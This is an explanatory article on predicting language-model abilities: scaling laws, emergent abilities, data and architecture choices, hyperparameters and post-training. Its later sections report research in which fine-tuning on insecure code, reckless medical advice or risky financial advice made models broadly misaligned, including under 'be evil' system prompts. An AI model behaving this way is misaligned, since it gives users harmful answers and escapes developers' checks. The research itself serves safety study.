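Some tasks don't follow an S-shaped curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat for a long time before rising suddenly. The tasks included standard tests such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most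 plausible continuation of a short description.

Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend. Training losses are not comparable between models trained on different data, so researchers measure every model's loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two well-known collections, C4 and RedPajama, and changed the text used to measure loss while keeping the models and their test scores the same. When the text came from C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When it was code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of questions within a conversation, the same switch reversed which group was ahead.

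Of ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, three had clearly different trends in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but closely followed a scaling law in the other, which used more answer options. BoolQ had no visible trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend emerged in the other study, whose models covered a wider range.

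The BoolQ case suggests that more than 39% of tasks could be forecast, since some of the other 61% may only need a wider range of models or a more flexible curve. A different selection of tasks can also give a much better result. In *ShapleyLaw* (2026), the correlation between loss and accuracy on six English tasks ranged from −0.909 to −0.997, which is close to perfect. But nobody can be sure beforehand whether a new task will be predictable.

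Even within one model family, the relationship between loss and task scores can reverse during training. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage in which task scores rose as the loss fell, and a second in which lower final losses went with worse scores. The likely cause, according to the report, was a mismatch between the second-stage data and the tasks. Only about 10% of that data was code, for example, so a model could fit the mixture better overall while getting worse at code. All these forecasts also concern base models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can change task scores substantially even when the amount of computing used for pretraining stays the same.

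Better methods recover part of what the simple curves lose. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the S-shaped curve with a small neural network called NeuNeu. Its inputs are a training run's task scores so far, the amount of computing between them, and the probability that the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of test text, with no averaging. They trained NeuNeu on 144 published runs and tested it on others, including runs with larger models and one with a different kind of architecture. After seeing the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu forecast scores for the rest with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. The S-shaped curve had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The gain varied a lot from task to task:

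| Task | Error when always forecasting the task's usual score | S-shaped curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 points | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

About 90% of the overall improvement came from using a neural network with the run's past scores as input, and only about 10% from the individual token probabilities. A version without loss information still beat the S-shaped curve. So a model's early results on a task seem more useful than exact knowledge of its future loss, although some of the gain may come from the network's flexibility.

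NeuNeu also gives a range around each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the actual score 77.6% of the time, so a developer can put some trust in them. When Hu and colleagues tested predictions of which of two runs would finish with the better score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve and 50% for guessing. A major limitation is that NeuNeu needs data from the first fifth of a run, so a developer deciding whether to start a very expensive run still depends on smaller models. The tests also covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so they don't show how well NeuNeu would forecast performance on free-form writing or work as an agent.

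### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers once argued heatedly about the sudden rises among these tasks. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their test as whether a model family performs at chance up to a certain scale and then rises well above chance. (The term has no special connection with emergent misalignment.) If abilities really appear this way, researchers cannot foresee them from the performance of small models.

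Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps were produced by the choice of metric. One example is GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition. Suppose an answer has four digits, all four must be right, and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability q. The score is then q^4. A score of 8% corresponds to a q of 53%, and 80% to a q of 95%. The smaller versions, which scored below 1%, could have had a q of up to about 32%. On this reading, the models were getting steadily better at individual digits, and the score jumped because an answer counted only if every digit was right.

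Du and colleagues then showed that some jumps in ability remain even with continuous metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that these abilities appear when the pretraining loss falls below a tipping point. Du and colleagues proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. A large model with too little training may therefore lack an ability that a smaller, well-trained one has.

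*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow, but not others. Random variation between training runs explains some of the remaining jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that the same task can seem to improve smoothly or suddenly depending on which random seeds a researcher plots.

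The mirage argument helps with forecasting, but only partly. A developer who already has a task in mind and knows the right answers can track the probability that small models give those answers, and so get an early sign of progress. This doesn't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test. And because a person who needs a correct sum needs every digit to be right, the model's usefulness still jumps even if the underlying progress was gradual.

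### Choosing a data recipe with small models

Developers often need a ranking of their options more than an exact score. For example, they may have several data recipes but only enough money to train one large model. They usually train a small model on each recipe and pick the best one, assuming the ranking will be the same at full size.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three random seeds. The recipes differed in their sources, filtering, removal of duplicates and mixing. The researchers used the small models to predict which recipe in each of the 300 possible pairs would give the better billion-weight model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

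Results from models with 150 million weights predicted the right winner in about 80% of pairs, or roughly 240 of the 300, where coin tosses would get 150. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per weight, so the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size, and a 150-million-weight run needs only about 2% as much as a full one. Most of the mistakes are probably in pairs that are nearly equal, where a wrong choice does little harm.

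Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none gave more accurate decisions than this simple ranking for the same amount of computing. Scaling laws ought to do better, because they can in principle detect a recipe that is worse at small sizes but better at large ones, which no comparison at a single size can.

Ranking the recipes with small models took about 100,000 times less computing for ARC-Easy than for some other tests. For BoolQ, hardly any prediction worked until the researchers used partly trained copies of the target models. A test is useful for ranking recipes if their scores differ widely, or if scores vary little between repeated runs of the same recipe.

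The threshold problem came up again here, but this time changing the metric helped on two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Small models can hardly write a working program, so their accuracy on these tests gave almost no indication of which recipe was best. When Magnusson and colleagues instead ranked the recipes by the probability that the small models gave to the correct program, they picked the recipe with the better final accuracy about 80% of the time. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests. None of the models in these results had more than a billion weights, so it is uncertain how well the 80% figure would hold for a commercial model hundreds of times that size.

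### Different architectures, same data

Most language models, including Meta's open Llama family, are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at every earlier token when predicting the next one. Mamba instead reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation for long texts but may lose details. Two designs this different might be expected to learn different things from the same text.

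Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for such differences in over 6,000 checkpoints. For each checkpoint they plotted its loss on general text against its loss on test questions, counting only the tokens of the right answer. As a model trains, its checkpoints trace out a line:

```
test loss = E_test + K × (general loss − E_general)^r
```

E_test and E_general are the lowest losses that this kind of model could reach on the two types of text, and K and r are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one factor at a time, trained again, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same line.

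New pretraining data moved the line a long way. A switch between Llama and Mamba hardly moved it, and neither did the model's size, the length of text it could read at once, or the settings of the training algorithm. A different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually had only a small effect. The pattern is visible in the losses of models with about 420 million weights after some 8 billion tokens:

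| Pretraining data | Llama, five tests | Mamba, five tests | Llama, MMLU only | Mamba, MMLU only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 4.04 | 3.88 | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 4.68 | 4.70 | 4.46 | 4.51 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.78 | 4.75 | 5.33 | 5.04 |

On the average of the five tests, the two architectures differ by at most 0.16, while changing the training data makes a difference of up to 0.87. Training on educational web pages instead of C4 more than halved the loss on MMLU. For these models, data is therefore a better guide than architecture to performance on MMLU.

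An architecture can still be better or worse at reducing the general loss for a given amount of computing. The finding is that two models trained on the same data to the same general loss will have similar test losses. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on this result, because it allows researchers to compare designs by loss without running the tasks. But a predictable test loss can occur without any gain in accuracy. A Mamba model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, never rose above chance, although its loss on the same questions followed the law closely. Two models can therefore lie on the same line before either can answer the questions better than chance.

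A study of mixture-of-experts models found a clear exception. In these models, each layer contains many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. If a layer has 128 experts and the router picks 2, the model stores all 128 but uses only a fraction of its weights on any one token. Researchers therefore distinguish a model's total weights from its active weights, which are the ones it uses on a given token. The design reduces computation, and by 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all used it.

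In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens each, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active. Adding experts always lowered the training loss. As the loss fell, scores improved on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Scores on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, improved up to a point and then got worse as the loss kept falling. When two models trained on the same data had the same training loss, the one with more active experts did better at mathematics.

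The researchers attribute this to memory and reasoning having different needs. More experts give a model more room to store facts. But when the amount of text is fixed, adding experts leaves each one with fewer examples to learn from, and reasoning also benefits from more computation on each token. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per weight, or about 6 billion total weights for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. With more text, the best number of experts might be higher.

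Models with too many experts still did worse after Nakamura and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The same was true when they separately had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer, although both methods raised the scores. Coding tests showed a similar pattern. When the researchers removed all material derived from GSM8K from pretraining, the base models behaved as before, but the pattern after reinforcement learning changed somewhat, which they did not explain. They also found that models with different numbers of experts solved different GSM8K problems, so a user could not have inferred from similar average scores which questions a model would answer correctly.

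These results are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, mainly because the two teams tested different skills. The Llama and Mamba comparison used multiple-choice questions, mostly about knowledge and common sense, and none required a written solution in several steps. On HellaSwag, the one test that both teams used, the mixture-of-experts models also scored as their loss predicted. A second reason is that Llama and Mamba use all their weights on every token, whereas adding experts changes how much a model stores relative to how much it computes.

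More recent and much larger experiments fit this account. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) reports on 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens from the same collection. Some were Llama-style Transformers and the others were "linear" models, which, like Mamba, have a fixed-size memory. At 8 billion weights, the ordinary Transformer averaged 66.9% on 13 standard benchmarks, and six variants of the linear model averaged between 67.2% and 68.2%. Their losses on ordinary text were also close. Judged by these results alone, the two kinds of model would seem equivalent, or the linear ones slightly better.

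Allen-Zhu then gave the models a short passage that stated a person's year of birth and asked for the year. All of them were nearly perfect when the question came right after the passage. With 500 tokens of unrelated text in between, the Transformers still got at least 99.5% right, while the linear models got between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model got more than 73%, even though they had all trained on longer texts. This is probably because a Transformer can go back to the sentence itself, while a linear model can use only what is left in its summary of the text. Standard benchmarks barely reflect the difference because they mostly test what a model learned in training. The average loss barely reflects it either, since few tokens in ordinary text depend on one exact detail from 500 tokens earlier. The difference would matter more than a point on the benchmarks to a company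 that wants a model to answer questions about its own documents.

The same runs also showed that a small experiment can easily miss a real difference between architectures. An earlier comparison at 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens had found almost no difference, even after careful tuning. One of its designs added "Canon layers", which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens, but their benefit was smaller than the variation between random seeds. The later runs used at least ten times as much text, of better quality, and the benefit appeared in every matched comparison. At 8 billion weights, a Transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary Transformer's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. Allen-Zhu cannot say whether the quantity or the quality of the text made the difference. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were smaller still,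 so some of the agreement between Llama and Mamba may be due to experiments too small to detect a difference.

Experiments on small models can reveal such differences if the test isolates the right skill. An earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), trained small models on artificial tasks, each built around one ability. Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, did very well at storing knowledge but lagged at reasoning. The experiments also predicted the benefit of Canon layers, using models with fewer than 100 million weights, at a small fraction of the cost of training larger ones.

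### Learning from models that already exist

All the experiments above required training many new models. A cheaper approach is to look for patterns across models that developers have already published. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* for 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion weights. They left out mixture-of-experts models and any models with post-training.

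The researchers recorded each model's number of weights and training tokens, and design details such as the number of layers and how it represents word position. They also recorded how much of the training data was web text, code, books, reference works or academic writing. Many developers do not publish these shares, so the researchers estimated them from the models' own output. They had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and used a language model to sort the texts into categories. The categories it assigned to 300 documents agreed with a human annotator's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. The estimated shares of web text were close to the true shares where those were known.

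They then trained a statistical model to predict benchmark scores, once from size and number of tokens alone and once with the other features added. The extra features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. The largest gain was on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the mean error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. On HumanEval it fell from 8.1 to 6.9, and on MMLU from 4.0 to 3.5. These are useful improvements, but an error of 7 points on a coding test could easily put two competing models in the wrong order. The method also works only within the range of sizes and data quantities in the collection, so it cannot predict the scores of a model larger than those.

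Apart from size, most of the influential features concerned data. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code in their pretraining did better at programming and worse at several tests of everyday language, and a share of 15% to 25% seemed a fair compromise. Design details that do not affect size had minor effects. The three most favourable details were associated with gains of about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points, after a correction for the tendency of noisy results to look large. This agrees with *LLMs on the Line* on the tests that both studies used, but neither study covers skills that those tests do not measure.

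Patterns of this kind cannot establish what causes what, because nobody assigned recipes to models at random. A team that includes a lot of code, perhaps to build a programming assistant, may also filter its web pages differently, choose another tokenizer or train for longer. New design details spread through the field at the same time as better data, so an improvement due to cleaner text can look like the effect of a newer way of representing word positions. Developers also tend to publish the models that turned out well. A statistical model can use these associations to predict the score of the next typical release and still be wrong about the effect of changing only the share of code.

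Liu and colleagues therefore trained models with 460 million weights on different shares of code and web text. The results for code matched the pattern in the collection. The collection had also suggested that more web text makes models less truthful. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions followed this pattern, but on a finer measure based on probabilities, the model with 50% web text did slightly better than the one with 30%. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the planned run, so the results support the finding about code but don't settle the best share for a large model.

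## How much depends on hyperparameters and the length of training?

Two developers with the same data and the same architecture can still end up with different models, because each has to choose the hyperparameters. The ones that matter most here are the learning rate, weight decay, the batch size and the number of steps. For AdamW, the algorithm that trains most language models, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write each step in two parts, which simplify to

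```
w'     = w − r × g
w_next = w' − r × λ × w
```

w is a weight, r is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and g is a smoothed and rescaled estimate of the direction in which the loss rises. The first line is the correction from the data, and r sets its size. The second line shrinks every weight slightly towards zero, regardless of the data. With an r of 0.0003 and the usual λ of 0.1, one step removes only 0.003% of a weight. Over 10,000 steps, a weight that received no correction from the data would lose 26% of its size, or 95% with a λ of 1.0.

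The batch size is the number of examples the algorithm averages over before each correction. For a fixed amount of text, doubling the batch size halves the number of corrections. Most developers also change the learning rate during a run. They raise it from near zero at the start (warm-up) and lower it towards the end (learning rate decay, which is different from weight decay).

All of these settings can change a model without changing its loss, because a network with billions of weights can reach the same average error with many different combinations of weights. Large steps can carry the weights past a nearby solution to a more distant one. Weight decay favours small weights among solutions that fit the data equally well. Small batches make each correction noisier, which can affect which solution a run reaches. Extra steps can keep changing the weights after the loss has almost stopped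 falling.

### How sensitive is the loss?

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues measured how much these choices affect the loss itself. Their main experiment used about 3,800 training runs on models with 4 million to 268 million weights. They drew each run's settings at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate and 0.0001 to 1 for weight decay. They fixed the random seeds, so runs on models of the same size differed mainly in their hyperparameters.

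They then fitted scaling laws to the best result at each model size, varying how many configurations they chose it from. They could see no law with 4 configurations per size, and with 16 the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64 but forecast larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. No other choice in their method mattered as much. For example, researchers have long disputed how to count a model's weights, but all six ways they tried gave reasonable laws.

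The likely reason is that good settings are rarer in small models. Lourie and colleagues measured the share of configurations whose loss came within 0.1 bits per character of the best one. (Loss is measured per character instead of per token so that the choice of tokenizer doesn't affect it.) The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million weights and 28.1% for models with 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include a good configuration about 73% of the time at the larger size and 28% at the smaller one, which is about the same chance as a single try at the larger size.

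Larger models are thus less sensitive to hyperparameters, at least in their loss. Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent combinations of settings affect the loss near its best value, and this number fell to about one as models grew. They recommend searching thoroughly on small models, which takes far less compute. A single run with a billion weights uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

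This reassurance is limited, because the largest model in the experiment was tiny by commercial standards and the pattern was much weaker in a second architecture. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. When Lourie and colleagues moved these layers from before each block of computation to after it, larger models were only slightly easier to tune than small ones. Forecasts far beyond the measured sizes were also unreliable. Even with 128 runs at each of four sizes, repeated fits gave very different values for the lowest loss the architecture could ever reach.

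A tolerance of 0.1 bits per character is also loose. Han and colleagues compared base models whose losses differed by at most 0.098 per token, or about 0.03 bits per character at four or five characters per token. That difference would easily count as "close to the best" here, but the models still differed noticeably after fine-tuning.

### Equal loss, different models

Models fine-tuned to the same loss can differ in general ability if they were trained at different learning rates, so the loss alone is not enough to compare them. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four base models, each with about a billion weights, on a set of assistant conversations at a range of learning rates. They then compared checkpoints that had the same fine-tuning loss. Every model lost some general ability, as measured by six tests unrelated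 to the conversations, but the models trained at higher learning rates lost more.

Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single training steps. A larger step changes the model's hidden states roughly in proportion to its size, but it lowers the loss less than proportionally because a long step starts to overshoot. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 1 unit and shifts the hidden states by 1 unit, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 1.5 and shifts the states by 2. Lowering the loss by 3 units then takes either three small steps, which shift the hidden states by 3 units in total, or two large ones, which shift them by 4. The large steps therefore overwrite more of what the model learned in pretraining.

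This means that a forecast of a fine-tuned model's abilities should take the learning rate into account, even if the loss is already known. It does not establish that the lowest learning rate is always best. Rofin and colleagues matched the models on the training examples, so a higher rate might still have given better answers to new conversations.

### When to stop fine-tuning

The number of steps can matter even more for unwanted behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models for the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues had found after fine-tuning on insecure code, and recorded when it began. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128, which takes just over 40 steps, and saved about eight checkpoints. They used two random seeds for each model, except for one that had only one complete result.

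At each checkpoint, the model completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The misalignment gap was the average score of the version fine-tuned on secure code minus that of the version fine-tuned on insecure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the final gap was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other. In Qwen3-235B, it was 1.02 and 1.21. Three more models had a statistically significant gap with only one of the two seeds. The other seven showed no sign of the effect.

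In the seven runs with a significant gap, the models had usually learned most of the task before the gap appeared. The table gives the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code version was not significantly worse than the secure-code one, and how much of the task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step, out of 40 | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93.3% |
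| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100.0% |

On average, stopping at these points would have kept 93% of the task performance. For DeepSeek-V3.1, four fifths of the training added almost no skill at the task but made the model badly misaligned. A developer who watched only the task score would have had no warning of the misalignment and no reason to stop training.

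Early stopping works only if the developer tests for misalignment during the run, because the safe number of steps varies. It ranged from 8 to 36, and for Qwen3-235B it halved from one seed to the other. A developer who found step 24 safe in the first run and stopped there in the second would have trained for too long. "Safe" here means only that 720 completions showed no significant difference, so a small difference could have been missed.

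Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, 43% to 48% of its answers were misaligned, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% of the version trained on secure code. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. Under a prompt telling it to be evil, 45% of the early-stopped model's answers were misaligned, compared with 74% after full training and 36% after training on secure code.

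The training data matter too. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average when the training loss had fallen by only 39% of its eventual drop. Early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of that drop. Bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm, so learning the task and becoming misaligned may be nearly the same change.

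OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give customers intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default and changed nothing else about the training. The gap between the secure-code and insecure-code versions shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

Larger models were found to be less sensitive to their settings, but a large model whose loss hardly depends on them can still behave very differently after 8 steps of fine-tuning than after 40. Consistent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67, though it depends heavily on a few very large models.

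### Does the schedule matter, or only how much the model learns?

A lower learning rate may have helped GPT-4o because the model reached a different solution, as in the experiments of Rofin and colleagues, or because it learned less from the insecure code. The GPT-4o experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it did not compare the models at equal training loss.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the bad advice at least as well as the other, judging by training loss, but was better aligned on unrelated questions. A large difference in alignment within such a pair would mean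 that the schedule had led to a better solution.

The choice of schedule seemed at first to help. On the 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, the largest difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100, but it shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. Most of the apparent benefit was therefore probably chance, and a developer who used only the 24 questions could have chosen a schedule that made no real difference.

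In this experiment, training loss, which reflects how much the model had learned from the bad advice, predicted misalignment much better than the training schedule did. Models with a lower loss were more misaligned. On the larger question sets, the correlation between loss and alignment score was between 0.51 and 0.84, so loss accounted for roughly 25% to 70% of the variation between runs.

This only weakly supports the simpler explanation of the GPT-4o result. Zhang and colleagues tested the schedules on one model and one dataset. Runs with the same learning rate had very similar loss curves, so the schedules may have been too alike to lead to different solutions. Rofin and colleagues varied the learning rate itself over a wider range and found differences at equal loss, although they measured general ability, not misalignment. A developer can reasonably worry less about the shape of the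 schedule than about the learning rate and the number of steps.

Task performance and training loss can also differ as measures of how far training has gone, since the loss can keep falling after the task score has levelled off. Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no correlation between alignment and progress on the coding task, because the models had nearly mastered the task before they became misaligned. The two teams also used different data, and risky financial advice may resemble reckless medical advice more than it does insecure code.

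Earlier studies disagree about how the length of fine-tuning affects safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) contrasts two that varied the number of epochs, or passes through the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues found slightly less harmful behaviour after five epochs than after one, while Lyu and colleagues found that harmful behaviour generally increased with more epochs. Most such experiments used a single run with one group of settings, and researchers had rarely examined the learning rate. A published rate of harmful answers may therefore hold only for the settings used in that experiment.

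### When the worse base model becomes the better assistant

Pretraining settings can have effects that appear only after fine-tuning. Developers often choose them by the base model's loss, on the assumption that a better base model will make a better assistant. Han and colleagues tested this assumption for weight decay. They pretrained models of two designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with different amounts of weight decay, and then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including six that required written reasoning. The best setting depended on when they measured it:

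| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best weight decay for base-model loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row shows the clearest reversal. With weight decay of 0.1, the usual default, the base model had a loss of 2.6088. The loss was 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. A developer choosing by loss would have kept the first model, but the other two did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Models with more weight decay also kept their advantage when Han and colleagues varied the fine-tuning learning rate and batch size.

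Han and colleagues offer some possible reasons. In models with more weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the hidden states, which may have helped fine-tuning. These models also had a simpler attention structure and fitted their training texts less closely. The experiments do not show which of these differences, if any, caused the better results.

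Learning rate decay produced a similar reversal. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights and either lowered the learning rate at the end of pretraining, as most developers do, or kept it constant. The constant rate gave worse base models, with losses 0.071 and 0.127 higher than the best alternative and average scores on standard tests 1.7 and 0.8 points lower. After fine-tuning, however, these models scored higher than every model with a decaying rate, by 0.3 points at 1 billion weights and 1.1 points at 8 billion. The smaller lead could easily be chance, but the constant rate also gave better results at both sizes when the researchers added another stage of training before fine-tuning.

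The explanation may lie in sharpness, which is how much a model's predictions change when its weights change slightly. Fine-tuning is a small change to the weights, so it should disturb a sharp model more. Both Yano and colleagues and Rofin and colleagues found that models became sharper when the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, sharpness stayed flat for most of pretraining and then rose steeply once its developers began to lower the rate. From the same point, the model also forgot more when fine-tuned. This timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove cause and effect.

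Sharpness might also explain why more pretraining sometimes hurts. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues found that OLMo-1B became a worse assistant when pretrained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens, although the base model kept improving. They did not see this in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens. Rofin and colleagues think the falling learning rate contributes more to the problem than the number of tokens.

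Lourie and colleagues found that learning rate decay reduced the squared error of scaling laws on larger models by 98%. Decay therefore makes a base model's loss easier to forecast, but it also seems to make that loss a poorer guide to the assistant built from the model.

In Han and colleagues' experiments, base models with a lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, and extreme weight decay worsened both the loss and the fine-tuned performance. The exceptions occurred among models whose losses were fairly close, and none of the models in these comparisons had more than 8 billion weights. Han and colleagues suggest that for very large models with long training, a much lower loss may outweigh any gain in adaptability. It is therefore reasonable to reject a base model with a much higher loss, but not to choose between models with similar losses on loss alone. It is safer to fine-tune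 each of those models on the intended data at several learning rates and rank the results, which takes little compute compared with pretraining.

Tests before fine-tuning are an even weaker guide to unwanted habits. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when fine-tuned on insecure code. But initial alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions (the correlation was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero). Initial alignment may indicate how easily a model loses alignment under any fine-tuning, but not how much extra harm a particular bad dataset will do.

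Zhang and colleagues had more success with the narrower task of predicting which prompts would bring out the worst answers. A model's hidden states on each prompt before the harmful fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the differences in score between prompts afterwards. However, fitting this relationship required scores from the fine-tuned model on other prompts, so the method cannot replace the fine-tuning. It could help a tester decide what to ask next once a fine-tuned model exists.

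## How do training rewards change behaviour they were not meant to change?

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The software samples several outputs for a task and passes each one to a reward signal, which returns a number. The reward signal may be a program that runs tests on code, or a second model that rates answers and has the same biases as any other judge. One common method compares each output with the others for the same task, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely:

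```
advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

change in weights ∝ sum over outputs of
                    advantage × (direction that makes that output more likely)
```

Suppose the model writes eight programs, and two pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The algorithm makes every token in a passing program more likely and every token in a failing one less likely, whether or not the token affected the result. If an odd variable name appears in one of the two passing programs and three of the six failing ones, the increases and decreases roughly cancel. If it appears in both passing programs and the same three failing ones, it becomes more common, even if it had nothing to do with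 passing.

The formula also means that a run can reinforce only what the model tries. If all eight programs fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Someone who reads a reward signal's code therefore knows what it would score highly, but not which habits will appear in the high-scoring outputs.

A reward in one setting can change behaviour in another because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, and nothing in the training formula itself limits the change to the rewarded setting. The change may still stay local if those weights matter little elsewhere, or if other training pushes the opposite way. In the German experiment of Clarke and colleagues, clean examples kept the change local by tying the habit to the name Michael.

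### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case in a commercial product is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for "goblin" to be included in the check. Use of the word had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The usual warning signs, a drop in a test score or a jump in a training metric, had not appeared.

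An earlier increase in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" did not look serious, and OpenAI found the source only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy answers as in other answers.

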